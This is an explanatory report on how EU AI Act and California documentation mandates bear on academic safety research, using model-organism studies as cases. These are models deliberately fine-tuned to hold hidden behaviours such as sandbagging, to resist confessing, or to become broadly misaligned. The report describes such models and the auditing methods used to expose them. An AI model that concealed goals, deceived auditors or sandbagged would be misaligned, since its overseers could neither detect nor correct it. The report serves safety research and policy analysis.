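# Effects of documentation mandates on academic and independent AI safety research

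## Independent safety research and the documentation rules that reach it

A documentation mandate is a legal duty to record, and often to publish, how someone trained or modified an AI model and what data they used. The European Union and California both have such mandates. They most obviously apply to companies that build large commercial models, but some definitions also cover people who modify someone else's model. Independent researchers, who study AI safety outside the company that made the model, with or without a university post, routinely modify models this way. Nobody has yet established whether the mandates discourage their work, help it or barely affect it.

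An ordinary safety experiment can raise the question of whether documentation rules apply to it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe how their team at Northeastern University in Boston fine-tuned language models on medical exam questions from four public benchmarks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. The team deliberately trained the models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment when the patient was young, and a low dose when the patient was Asian. They then put the data and the trained models on Hugging Face, a public hosting site. Such models are called model organisms because researchers deliberately train them to show a flaw, such as bias or deception, in order to study it. Since the researchers know which flaw they planted,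 they can check whether an inspection tool finds it.

A research team that uploads a fine-tuned model may have to provide documentation under California law. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. Fine-tuning can count as such a modification under section 3110 of the California Civil Code, and section 3111 applies even if the download is free.

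In the EU, the duties fall on the provider, the AI Act's term for whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under their own name. California's term is "developer". Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and this triggers most provider duties. The Act's training data rules apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act also contains a research exemption, a clause that frees research, researchers or research institutions from some or all of a law's duties. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that this exemption covers building and using a model for research, but not publishing it.

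A disclosure rule requires developers to publish a training data summary, which is a short description of the training data rather than the data itself. A modification rule determines when someone who changes an existing model takes on a developer's duties. Safety researchers rarely train large models from scratch, so a disclosure rule usually applies to them only if a modification rule makes them developers.

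Much therefore depends on how a legislature measures a modification. One measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that some governance approaches already use compute thresholds to decide who must manage risks. Most academic fine-tuning uses very little compute compared with the original training, so a high threshold would exempt it. California's test is whether the change materially affects what the system does. A model organism would probably meet that test, because researchers make one in order to change a model's behaviour.

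### Why the work needs weights and data

Experiments like the Northeastern one start from an open-weight model, whose learned parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. The alternative is to use a model through the company's interface, usually an API, which lets a researcher's program send text and receive text back. That is enough for some studies, but often not for making model organisms.

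For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with 6,000 chat transcripts or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Each stage of training produced a small set of added parameters, and the team merged the two sets by summing them, which is not possible through an interface that returns only text.

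Wang and colleagues' method depends on the weights in the same way. Heavy fine-tuning tends to damage a model's general abilities, so they blend the flawed model back toward the original:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

W₀ stands for the original weights, W₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and q for a number between 0 and 1. The planted behaviour is at full strength when q = 1 and gone when q = 0. The researchers also compare the two models' internal activity on 10,000 web passages to see whether the difference reveals the planted behaviour too easily.

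Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies of how fine-tuning breaks safeguards used this kind of access. Outsiders can also find a good deal by prompting alone. In the AuditBench tests, an AI agent looking for the hidden behaviour succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best prompting tool, which did better than tools that read the model's internals. This counts against the claim that serious auditing always needs the weights. Weights are still needed, though, because somebody had to build the 56 flawed models used in the test.

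Other research needs more than text from the start. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say that some interpretability and alignment research requires direct access to parameters, which APIs alone do not provide. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), fine-tuning a model on a training objective that the evaluator chooses helps in the search for hidden behaviours, but this access also makes it easier for outsiders to reconstruct parts of a secret model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny. They add that secure ways of granting it are possible but that practice lags behind.

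A company can also withdraw a model that sits behind an API, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, but nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues treat this permanence as a serious hazard because it applies equally to dangerous models. It is an advantage for open replication, the independent repetition of a published experiment with public models, data and code, because the model being studied remains available.

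Wang and colleagues, for example, reused 80 model organisms that another team had released, retraining them using a different method and comparing the results. The originals scored 85.7% of the base model's level on a test of chat quality and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining recovered much of the loss, which can distort conclusions about which inspection tools work. The researchers could not have made this comparison without the released models.

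Tse and colleagues concede that no one can reproduce a model's training from end to end using its weights without the datasets and training code. Companies usually say little about their data, and Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this makes it harder for researchers and auditors to judge how the data affects safety. They also consider independent replication of the largest models too expensive, however well documented the models are, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

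### How a mandate could reduce research, or help it

The usual worry about mandates is a chilling effect, in which people avoid doing or publishing lawful, useful work because they fear legal trouble or cost. This could happen in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

Documenting the fine-tuning data should take little time, because researchers generally know what went into their own dataset; a page or so would describe the transcripts behind one AuditBench model. The work increases if the duty extends to the base model, whose training data the researcher has never seen, or if each of 56 models needs its own document. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a much stronger objection to AB 412, a proposed California law that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. In Techdirt's *California's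 AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), he argues that developers practically cannot comply because the required information often does not exist. His argument applies only partly to a summary duty, which is far less demanding.

Legal uncertainty can stop a project that the law would allow. If a university's lawyers cannot tell from the definitions above whether an upload counts, they have reason to refuse it, even when the paperwork would take only an afternoon. The university may face a penalty if they wrongly approve the upload, whereas hardly anyone notices when a paper appears without its model. Refusal also conflicts with the norms of the field, since major conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to publish their models and code. A clear research exemption would help, and so might a safe harbor, which is a promise or law that protects people from penalties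 if they keep to stated conditions. Either would have to be worded precisely to resolve the lawyers' uncertainty.

Researchers also depend on companies for models and datasets. A company that would rather not describe its training data might keep a model's weights closed or stop sharing a dataset. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a system near the frontier. If DeepSeek had kept the model closed, an exemption for academics would not have made that research possible. Companies already withhold data to protect intellectual property, competitive position and security, so one more closed release is weak evidence of a mandate's effect.

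A published summary of training data can also give a potential copyright plaintiff somewhere to start. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset source to check and when the developer collected it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) put the number of copyright suits against AI developers at nearly 30 in May 2025. The risk of a suit varies widely across safety research. It is low for a team that fine-tunes on transcripts it generated itself and much higher for one that assembles and releases a large collection of web text.

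Documentation mandates could still help researchers learn more about the models they study. Casper and colleagues describe mixed results from several teams' attempts to make models safer by filtering dangerous material out of training data, which better documentation might help explain. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning biohazard knowledge as defences added after training did, but another filtering effort, applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. Comparing the two is hard partly because model documentation often omits how much data the developers filtered and how much compute they used to do it.

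A mandate that made those figures public would be directly useful. A list of dataset sources would be less useful, and for some questions it would not help at all. In the *Singapore Consensus*, for example, Bengio and colleagues discuss methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, which researchers cannot use without the examples. More detailed disclosures are therefore more useful to researchers, but also to plaintiffs. Training data rules also may not cover what researchers most need to know about one another's models. Wang and colleagues looked at eleven earlier works on model organisms and found that none had fully reported whether the models could still hold a normal conversation. A description of the training data would not reveal this.

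### What would count as evidence

Chilling effects are hard to measure because the evidence would be work that was never done. Frederick Schauer, who wrote the leading theoretical account, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Researchers have since become more optimistic, because they can compare behaviour before and after a sudden legal or political change.

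*Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2020) examined copyright enforcement on Twitter. It followed 9,818 accounts and more than five million tweets, and found evidence that people tweeted less as a result. *Measuring the Chilling Effect of Late-Term Abortion Limits* (Dorf, 2015) presents a study by Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Dorf whose design suits the present question even better. They looked at abortions in roughly the last month before a state's legal cut-off, which were still lawful. There were fewer of these where a state banned late-term abortion, even after they controlled for the number of providers and for public opinion. The counterpart for AI would be a fall in uploads among researchers whom the rules plainly do not cover.

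Hosting sites are public, so uploads can be counted, but the total could rise as the field grows even if the rules deter some people. The share of model organism papers that release their weights would be a better measure. A comparison group unaffected by the rules is harder to find, because California's duty depends on whether Californians can use the model, and a model on a worldwide hosting site is available to them wherever it was uploaded from.

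Surveys can identify projects that never got past planning, but what people say they would do under a hypothetical law is weaker evidence than what they did under a real one. Documented withdrawals are valuable evidence, such as a model removed from a hosting site for a stated legal reason or a written refusal from a university's lawyers. A few such cases would establish that a mechanism operates, but not how often.

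The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that California's fine-tuning clause could extend the law to "a vast array of businesses" that deploy leading models in their products. This is an informed opinion about how broadly the clause might apply, and it may well make other lawyers more cautious, but it is not evidence that anyone has abandoned a project. A single researcher's complaint is slightly better evidence, and it becomes useful once someone can establish what the researcher had planned, who stopped it and whether the mandate was the reason.

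## How the emergent misalignment models were made, released and reused

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, trained their own versions on different data and used the resulting models to test inspection tools. Most of this work was done in public, so readers can see how much safety researchers already document and where a legal duty to document more would hinder them.

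### The original models

The training data for Betley and colleagues' paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces the dataset to an earlier one by Hubinger and colleagues, who had studied models with planted deceptive behaviour. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o praised dictators and recommended crimes, although none of the examples did either. GPT-4o's weights are secret, but Betley's team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and published the resulting model.

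The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior", so 6% is the better guide. A second AI model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

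Copies that the team trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a more revealing control, in which the team kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The text of this dataset is almost the same as that of the original vulnerable-code dataset, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

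In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. They published their models as LoRA adapters, small files of added weights that a user loads on top of the original model.

Their datasets can misalign quite small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used them to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They asked each copy 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times each. The misaligned share of answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one, even though they required a coherence score of 70. Each training run took fewer than 400 steps and used very little compute compared with the thresholds in EU law.

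### Which results held up

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the GPT-4o result. They also produced misalignment by training on bad advice in eight fields, including law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions for each. Training on matching sets of correct advice did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

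The insecure-code result has been much harder to repeat on open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code on both seeds. Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the reverse of the expected pattern, with 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the supposedly harmless educational version. The research group EleutherAI used the same open-weight model as Betley and colleagues and got no misaligned answers, "for reasons we don't currently understand".

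This does not undermine Haseeb and Tahir's result, because bad advice appears to be a stronger trigger than bad code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues on Qwen3-32B in which insecure code produced no misalignment and medical data produced about 42% misalignment.

Training settings also strongly affect how much misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every five steps and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before any misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Two teams with the same base model and data could therefore get opposite results. This may have happened to EleutherAI, though nobody has shown it. A training data summary would not have helped EleutherAI find out, because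 it would not include the learning rate or the number of steps.

Misalignment rates from different papers are also hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that coherence fell after fine-tuning in all eight open-weight models it covers, by up to 0.265 on a 0-to-1 scale (for Qwen3-8B). Graders exclude incoherent answers, so the misalignment rate for a less coherent model is calculated from a smaller and possibly skewed sample.

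### Reuse by other teams

Other research teams now use the released models in their own tests. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 model organisms built on seven base models. They trained 20 themselves and took 13 from other teams, including six from Turner and colleagues.

They compared each organism's internal activity on unrelated web text with its base model's, as the Northeastern team later did, and averaged the difference over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). Translating that difference into words often revealed the training subject. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and investing terms such as "options". An AI auditor with these readouts worked out the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An auditor that could only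 chat with the organisms did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues conclude from this success that the model organisms are unrealistically easy to read. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible during training. Wang and colleagues at Northeastern tried this with chat data, and the models' written reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons, so they advise against it unless there is another reason to do it. The two findings do not directly conflict, because Minder and colleagues tested ordinary web text and the Northeastern models had almost no readable traces to remove.

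The Northeastern team also audited 163 of its own clinical organisms and found that the training method affects which conclusions an audit can support. Models that learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers kept more of their medical accuracy than models that copied target answers. In 19 organisms released by another team, a simple inspection tool tended to reveal the planted behaviour more clearly in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, but they are a good reason to publish the training method along with the data.

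The releases have most visibly helped small teams. Nadaf, who lists no institution, used Turner's three adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Suppressing one pattern of internal activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training would otherwise have taught. Haseeb and Tahir, at Lahore University of Management Sciences, needed only the datasets. When they replaced the output of five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with the original model's output, misaligned answers from the financial model fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, on a test of just nine prompts.

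Researchers have also reused AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two new inspection methods and tests them on AuditBench. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes rebuilding model organisms from four of AuditBench's document sets. This was possible because Sheshadri and colleagues had released the training data and the code that generates the models.

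Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used seven AuditBench models, which they chose with a preregistered check of how clearly each one showed its documented behaviour compared with the base model. Such a check would help anyone reusing a model organism, because the release page describes the behaviour its makers tried to plant, which may be weaker in practice.

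### What the release pages document

Documentation varies widely, even within this one family of models. Betley and colleagues described their open-weight model in three sentences on its Hugging Face page, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, naming the paper, the base model and the "insecure" dataset and adding a short warning. The site displayed a notice that the page's metadata, which would normally include a licence, was empty or missing. The whole description is 350 bytes, according to the file list for *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* on the team's Emergent Misalignment account. EleutherAI's page for its failed replication is about as short.

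At the other extreme, an individual Hugging Face user, cds-jb, trained a version of the medical model on Qwen3-14B and documented it in detail. The page for this model, *em-bad_medical-broad*, gives the dataset's file name, origin and size (7,049 rows), the training settings and the script. It also includes test results, in which 23.8% of the model's answers outside medicine were misaligned, compared with 0.0% for the base model.

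| Release page | Data | Training method | Licence | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen Coder Insecure* | Dataset name | "Finetuned", no settings | None | Not for production use |
| EleutherAI's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* | Link to a code repository | "Finetune", no settings | None | None, but reports that the effect did not appear |
| cds-jb | File name, origin and row count | Full settings and script | None in the page's text | Do not deploy, serve to users or act on its advice |

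A legal mandate would add little work for cds-jb, who has already written most of a training data summary. Betley and colleagues would have had to add the number, source and legal status of the examples, and they already knew the first two. The work would take perhaps an hour or two for either model. California's list of required items is longer, but most would need only a line for a small synthetic dataset.

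AuditBench would take longer, perhaps a day or two. It has 28 main datasets, one for each combination of 14 behaviours and two kinds of training data, plus those that train the models not to confess. But the same pipelines produced them, so the summaries could share most of their text. These guesses cover only the fine-tuning data, not the data Qwen and Llama were originally trained on.

A mandate might also do some good here. Featherless, a commercial host, has a page titled *Llama 3.1 8B risky financial advice sft* (2026) for a model that an account called longtermrisk published. Featherless describes the model as "designed for applications requiring specialized financial advice" and lists a licence that allows commercial use. It is almost certainly a deliberately flawed research model, because its name matches Turner's financial dataset and Betley's team copied its own insecure-code model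 from the same account.

One required sentence about the training data would have given the host an accurate description to repeat. FriendliAI, another host, displays a detailed card for a financial-advice model, with sample outputs that make the problem obvious. The case for documentation is stronger here than in most of the research uses, because the people at risk are customers who have never heard of model organisms.

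### Blind tests

Some research depends on auditors not knowing what is wrong with a model. In Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective or how the model had learned it. A public description of the training data would have ruined the exercise.

The simplest solution is to run the test before publishing the model. Anthropic's researchers held their auditing game before publishing anything, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the model with its datasets only in December 2025. A documentation duty that begins at publication would not have interfered with that game, but it would interfere with an open contest in which anyone can download the model and look for the flaw, because the model has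 to be published first.

AuditBench partly avoids this by giving its investigating agent access to the model but no description of the behaviour. In the public release, however, the file names give the behaviours away. On the auditing-agents page, where the models and data are available, they end in phrases such as "research_sandbagging" (deliberately poor work on research tasks) and "animal_welfare", so a human auditor who downloads one of these models knows the answer before starting. The training data of future AI auditors may also include descriptions of all 14 behaviours, which would make their task closer to choosing from a list than to an open search.

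A high-level summary only partly avoids the problem. "Six thousand synthetic chat transcripts in English" does not reveal a flaw, but "medical advice" narrows the search considerably. In Minder and colleagues' study, the chat-only auditor failed to find even the topic for most of the organisms. Some methods can also work from a topic alone. Kane and colleagues look for a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of it and seeing how readily the model learns it. Examples that merely favoured rapid AI deployment were enough to distinguish a model trained to oppose AI regulation from its base model.

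Even knowing the format of the training data could help an auditor choose tools. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on invented documents, but its gains on models trained on chat transcripts were modest.

One summary for a whole batch of models would be a reasonable compromise. It could list every topic and format in the batch without linking any to a particular model. This would suit a large collection such as AuditBench much better than a contest built around one model.

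### Hazardous training data

Turner and colleagues protect their datasets with a password to deter automated scraping. The concern is plausible because a file of confident but harmful medical answers could end up in someone else's training data, and these experiments show that training on such files can make a model misaligned. cds-jb respects the restriction by sending readers to the original release.

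A high-level summary handles this conflict much better than it handles blind tests. Saying that a dataset contains 7,049 examples of harmful medical advice hurts nobody, because the danger is in the answers. Some subjects would need more care. If a team had selected papers on making a pathogen more dangerous, a list of those papers could help someone with bad intentions, so the summary would have to describe the collection by subject and size instead.

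Withholding the training data also protects less than it appears to once the weights are public. Minder and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the models' internal activity, then added that difference back into the fine-tuned models as they generated text. The output closely resembled the training data, although the researchers did not recover the original files. The resemblance hardly matters for bad financial advice, but it might for hazardous technical material, and then the weights would need protecting too.

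Some research, again, needs the examples themselves, not just a safe summary of the dataset's size and subject. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before any training, whether a dataset will make a model misaligned. Their best system has an AI agent read a sample of the examples, usually 100 to 200 out of 1,000, and combines the agent's judgement with other measurements. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it did not, the system ranks them correctly about 80% of the time.

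"Python tasks answered with vulnerable code" accurately describes both Betley's insecure dataset and the educational dataset used as a control, but only the insecure one made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Although Turner's datasets are password-protected, cds-jb trained new models on them, as did Haseeb and Tahir.

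## The EU AI Act and the publication of research models

Researchers who studied emergent misalignment relied on one another's uploaded models. The EU AI Act places few requirements on people while they build and study a model. Its duties begin when someone places the model on the market, and it is unsettled whether uploading a model's weights to Hugging Face alongside a paper counts as doing so.

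The fullest argument that it can count is in *Position* (2026), the ICML conference version of *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, by Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding, who work on AI and law at the University of Tübingen in Germany. They trace the problem partly to how the Act came about. The European Commission did not review the law's effect on academic research when proposing it in 2021, and critics complained that early drafts had no research exemption. Legislators then added several, in different places and with different wording.

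### What the research provisions cover

The Act begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of its articles. Unlike the articles, the recitals are not binding. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article but not to override a clear one.

The main exemption, Article 2(6), excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act entirely if they were developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 3 defines putting into service narrowly, as supplying an AI system for first use, either directly to the user or for the supplier's own use. A university that builds a system for its own lab, or gives one to a collaborator, easily fits this definition. A language model on its own fits less clearly, because Article 2(6) mentions models but the definition of putting into service mentions only systems.

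"Sole purpose" is also a strict test. Wernick and Meding think a system fails the test if anyone may use it for product-oriented research, so a university that works with a company may not know when its system no longer passes.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act, whatever the model is for, until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Both companies and universities can use this exemption, though companies probably need it more. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

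Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. An unreleased research model is therefore not legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is, and the training data rules do not apply to it. The exclusion ends once the model is placed on the market.

*Recital 25* of the AI Act gives respect for freedom of science as a reason for the two exemptions in Article 2. But it adds that any other AI system a researcher uses as a tool remains subject to the Act, and that researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

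Recital 97 of the AI Act restates the carve-out from the definition and adds that the duty to comply applies once someone places the model on the market. Wernick and Meding read this carve-out as a separate exemption for models with systemic risk, the most capable general-purpose models, and worry that it exists only in a non-binding recital. They seem to have misread the recital, which covers the definition of all general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) already contains the same carve-out in binding form.

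The AI Act's most generous wording for researchers is in Recital 109. It excludes people who build or use models for scientific research, or outside their profession, from the duties of general-purpose model providers, but encourages them to comply voluntarily. The recital does not include a cut-off for models that are placed on the market. However, no article contains the same exclusion.

None of these provisions defines scientific research. As Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, no EU law currently does so in its binding text. The Commission has proposed a definition for data protection law, and it could become a reference point for other legislation.

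### The argument that publication ends the exemption

Much AI research needs no exemption, because the Act puts its heaviest duties on prohibited systems, high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and general-purpose AI models. Wernick and Meding therefore first ask whether a researcher has built one of these, and then whether the researcher is a provider. The definition of a provider covers individuals and public bodies as well as companies, so a university or a doctoral student could qualify. The European Commission applies the rules to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the Northeastern team could be covered even though it is in Boston.

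Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering use inside the lab and direct supply to a collaborator, but not release through a public repository, which supplies the model to everyone. The exemptions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) no longer apply once the model is on the market, even if it is free. A team could therefore be exempt when it finishes its paper and become a provider, with the same duties as Meta or Google, when it uploads the model the next day.

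Article 2(6), unlike Article 2(8), does not expressly end at market placement, so one could also read it as permanently exempting a research-only model, even after its makers publish it. The phrase "sole purpose" makes this reading difficult, because people who publish a model cannot control what others use it for.

A researcher might also answer that publishing is part of research. Wernick and Meding have no legal definition of research to work from, so they use the Oxford English Dictionary's description, "systematic investigation or inquiry", and argue that an investigation can be complete without publication. They acknowledge that others may disagree. This is the weakest part of their case, because the same dictionary entry describes research as aimed at contributing to knowledge, and researchers contribute much less when nobody can check their work.

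Conferences encourage researchers to release their models, so a researcher who follows good practice may lose the exemption. In their conclusion, Wernick and Meding write that conference participants "are required to publish their AI systems or models", which overstates what they show earlier in the paper. A team can usually publish its findings without the weights. The law conflicts with a norm that benefits the field, and a nervous researcher can avoid the conflict by keeping the model private. ICML adds some pressure on the side of the law, because its research ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act.

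A team's choice of licence also affects its duties under the Act. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some duties, though not from the training data summary. A team might license its model only for scientific research, both to show that the model is not a product and to discourage companies from using it. Wernick and Meding point out that, under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model with this restriction could not qualify as open source, so the team would lose the partial exemption.

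The guidelines accept narrower safety terms, such as reasonable limits on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The makers of a model that gives bad medical advice could probably forbid clinical use and keep their open-source status, but they would lose it if they forbade all commercial use. The flawed financial-advice model on Featherless came with a licence that allowed commercial use. A research-only licence would have protected the public better, but the rules discourage such licences.

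### Whether an upload is a commercial activity

Under the EU AI Act, a person can become a provider by placing something on the market or by putting an AI system into service. Only the first applies to a general-purpose model on its own, and Article 3(10) requires that the model be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Whether an academic who uploads a model is a provider therefore depends mainly on whether the upload is a commercial activity. If it is not, the researcher is not a provider and needs no exemption.

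The Act does not define "commercial activity", but the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, explains it as supplying goods in a business-related context, according to Wernick and Meding's summary. Officials judge this case by case, considering what the goods are, who supplies them, how regularly and with what intentions. A non-profit organisation can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists usually fall outside the business context.

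On these criteria, a doctoral student who posts one LoRA adapter with a paper looks much more like the hobbyist than the manufacturer. A research institute that releases models every few months for companies to build on would be harder to classify, and a company's research team harder still. The guide's examples do not make clear how to classify a university.

Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" should have a broader meaning in the AI Act than in ordinary product law, which is mainly about health and safety. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and it lists public authorities among possible providers. They argue that excluding public bodies as non-commercial would defeat the Act's purpose, because many high-risk systems belong to public administration. They add that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity by deployers (those who use a system) but not by providers.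 They conclude that "commercial activity" includes professional activity in general, and therefore academic work.

The argument about public bodies is weaker than it looks, because a welfare office that builds and uses its own system for deciding benefits would be covered even if "commercial" had its ordinary meaning. The office becomes a provider by putting the system into service, and the definition of "putting into service" has no commercial condition. The argument about non-professional activity applies poorly to general-purpose models, because recital 109 expressly excludes the need for compliance by people who develop those models for non-professional purposes.

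Wernick and Meding also answer two broader objections. The first is that the Act should not restrict publication unless it does so explicitly, because freedom of science is a fundamental right under Article 13 of the EU Charter. They respond that the legislators addressed this freedom by writing exemptions, and that the exemptions do not account for publication. A court might give the Charter more weight, since EU judges prefer readings that respect fundamental rights when a law's wording is ambiguous. The second objection is that the Act is product safety law, which applies to finished products, not research results. Wernick and Meding agree in part, but note that an AI system may keep adapting after release, which makes it hard to say when it is finished.

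They are more sympathetic to the view that some research models should stay private. But they object that the Act poorly identifies such models, because its duties suit manufacturers and do not single out dangerous releases.

### What recital 109 adds for language models

Recital 109 is the best reply to Wernick and Meding on language models. It appears in a passage about how heavy the duties of general-purpose model providers should be. Someone who has never placed a model on the market is not a provider and has no such duties, so excluding only those people would have no effect. The recital's exclusion for researchers makes most sense if it also covers some who have released their models. Wernick and Meding cite the recital when they list the exemptions, but they do not address it in their replies to opposing views.

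Recital 109 mentions people who "develop or use" models but not people who release them, so it may have the same gap that Wernick and Meding find in Article 2(6). A recital also cannot create an exemption that the articles lack, but it can help a court interpret an undefined phrase such as "commercial activity". Reading that phrase in light of recital 109 would leave most academic uploads outside the Act.

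Even if fine-tuning did make a researcher a provider, under the recital their duties should cover only the modification. They could, for example, add information about new training data sources to the existing documentation, but would not have to describe how Meta trained Llama.

The European Commission states in *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers to common questions, that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before a model's release on the market. Wernick and Meding would agree, but they ask whether an academic upload is itself such a release, which the Commission's answer does not address.

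### Fine-tuned models compared with high-risk systems

Most model organisms take too little compute to make their developer a new provider, whether or not they are published. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Haseeb and Tahir's small fine-tuned models used far less.

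The argument matters more for researchers who train a base model from scratch. Wernick and Meding say that BLOOM, which a large international research collaboration built, may be a general-purpose AI model. Its makers did not modify an existing model, so they could not rely on the one-third rule. Their position would depend on the meaning of "commercial activity" and on recital 109.

The Act's high-risk duties apply to systems, and a file of weights is not normally a system. Adding a user interface turns a model into a system, and a demo on a project website can count too. Wernick and Meding therefore suggest that researchers might publish only the weights. This would be a sensible precaution for the Northeastern team's clinical models, since a chat page where visitors could ask for a diagnosis would look more like a medical product.

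Even then, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in the information supplied with it. It would therefore help to label a flawed clinical model clearly as intended only for testing inspection tools. If a company later offered the model to doctors, the company would have changed the intended purpose, and the original researchers would not be liable for the consequences. Wernick and Meding warn that this defence fails if the system poses obvious risks, because providers must also account for foreseeable misuse.

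| Step in the argument | Fine-tuned language model, weights only | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| The Act regulates what the researcher made | Rarely, because most fine-tuning uses too little compute | Yes, if the intended purpose is on the Act's list |
| Uploading it ends the research exemption | Doubtful, given recital 109 | More plausible, because recital 109 covers only general-purpose models |
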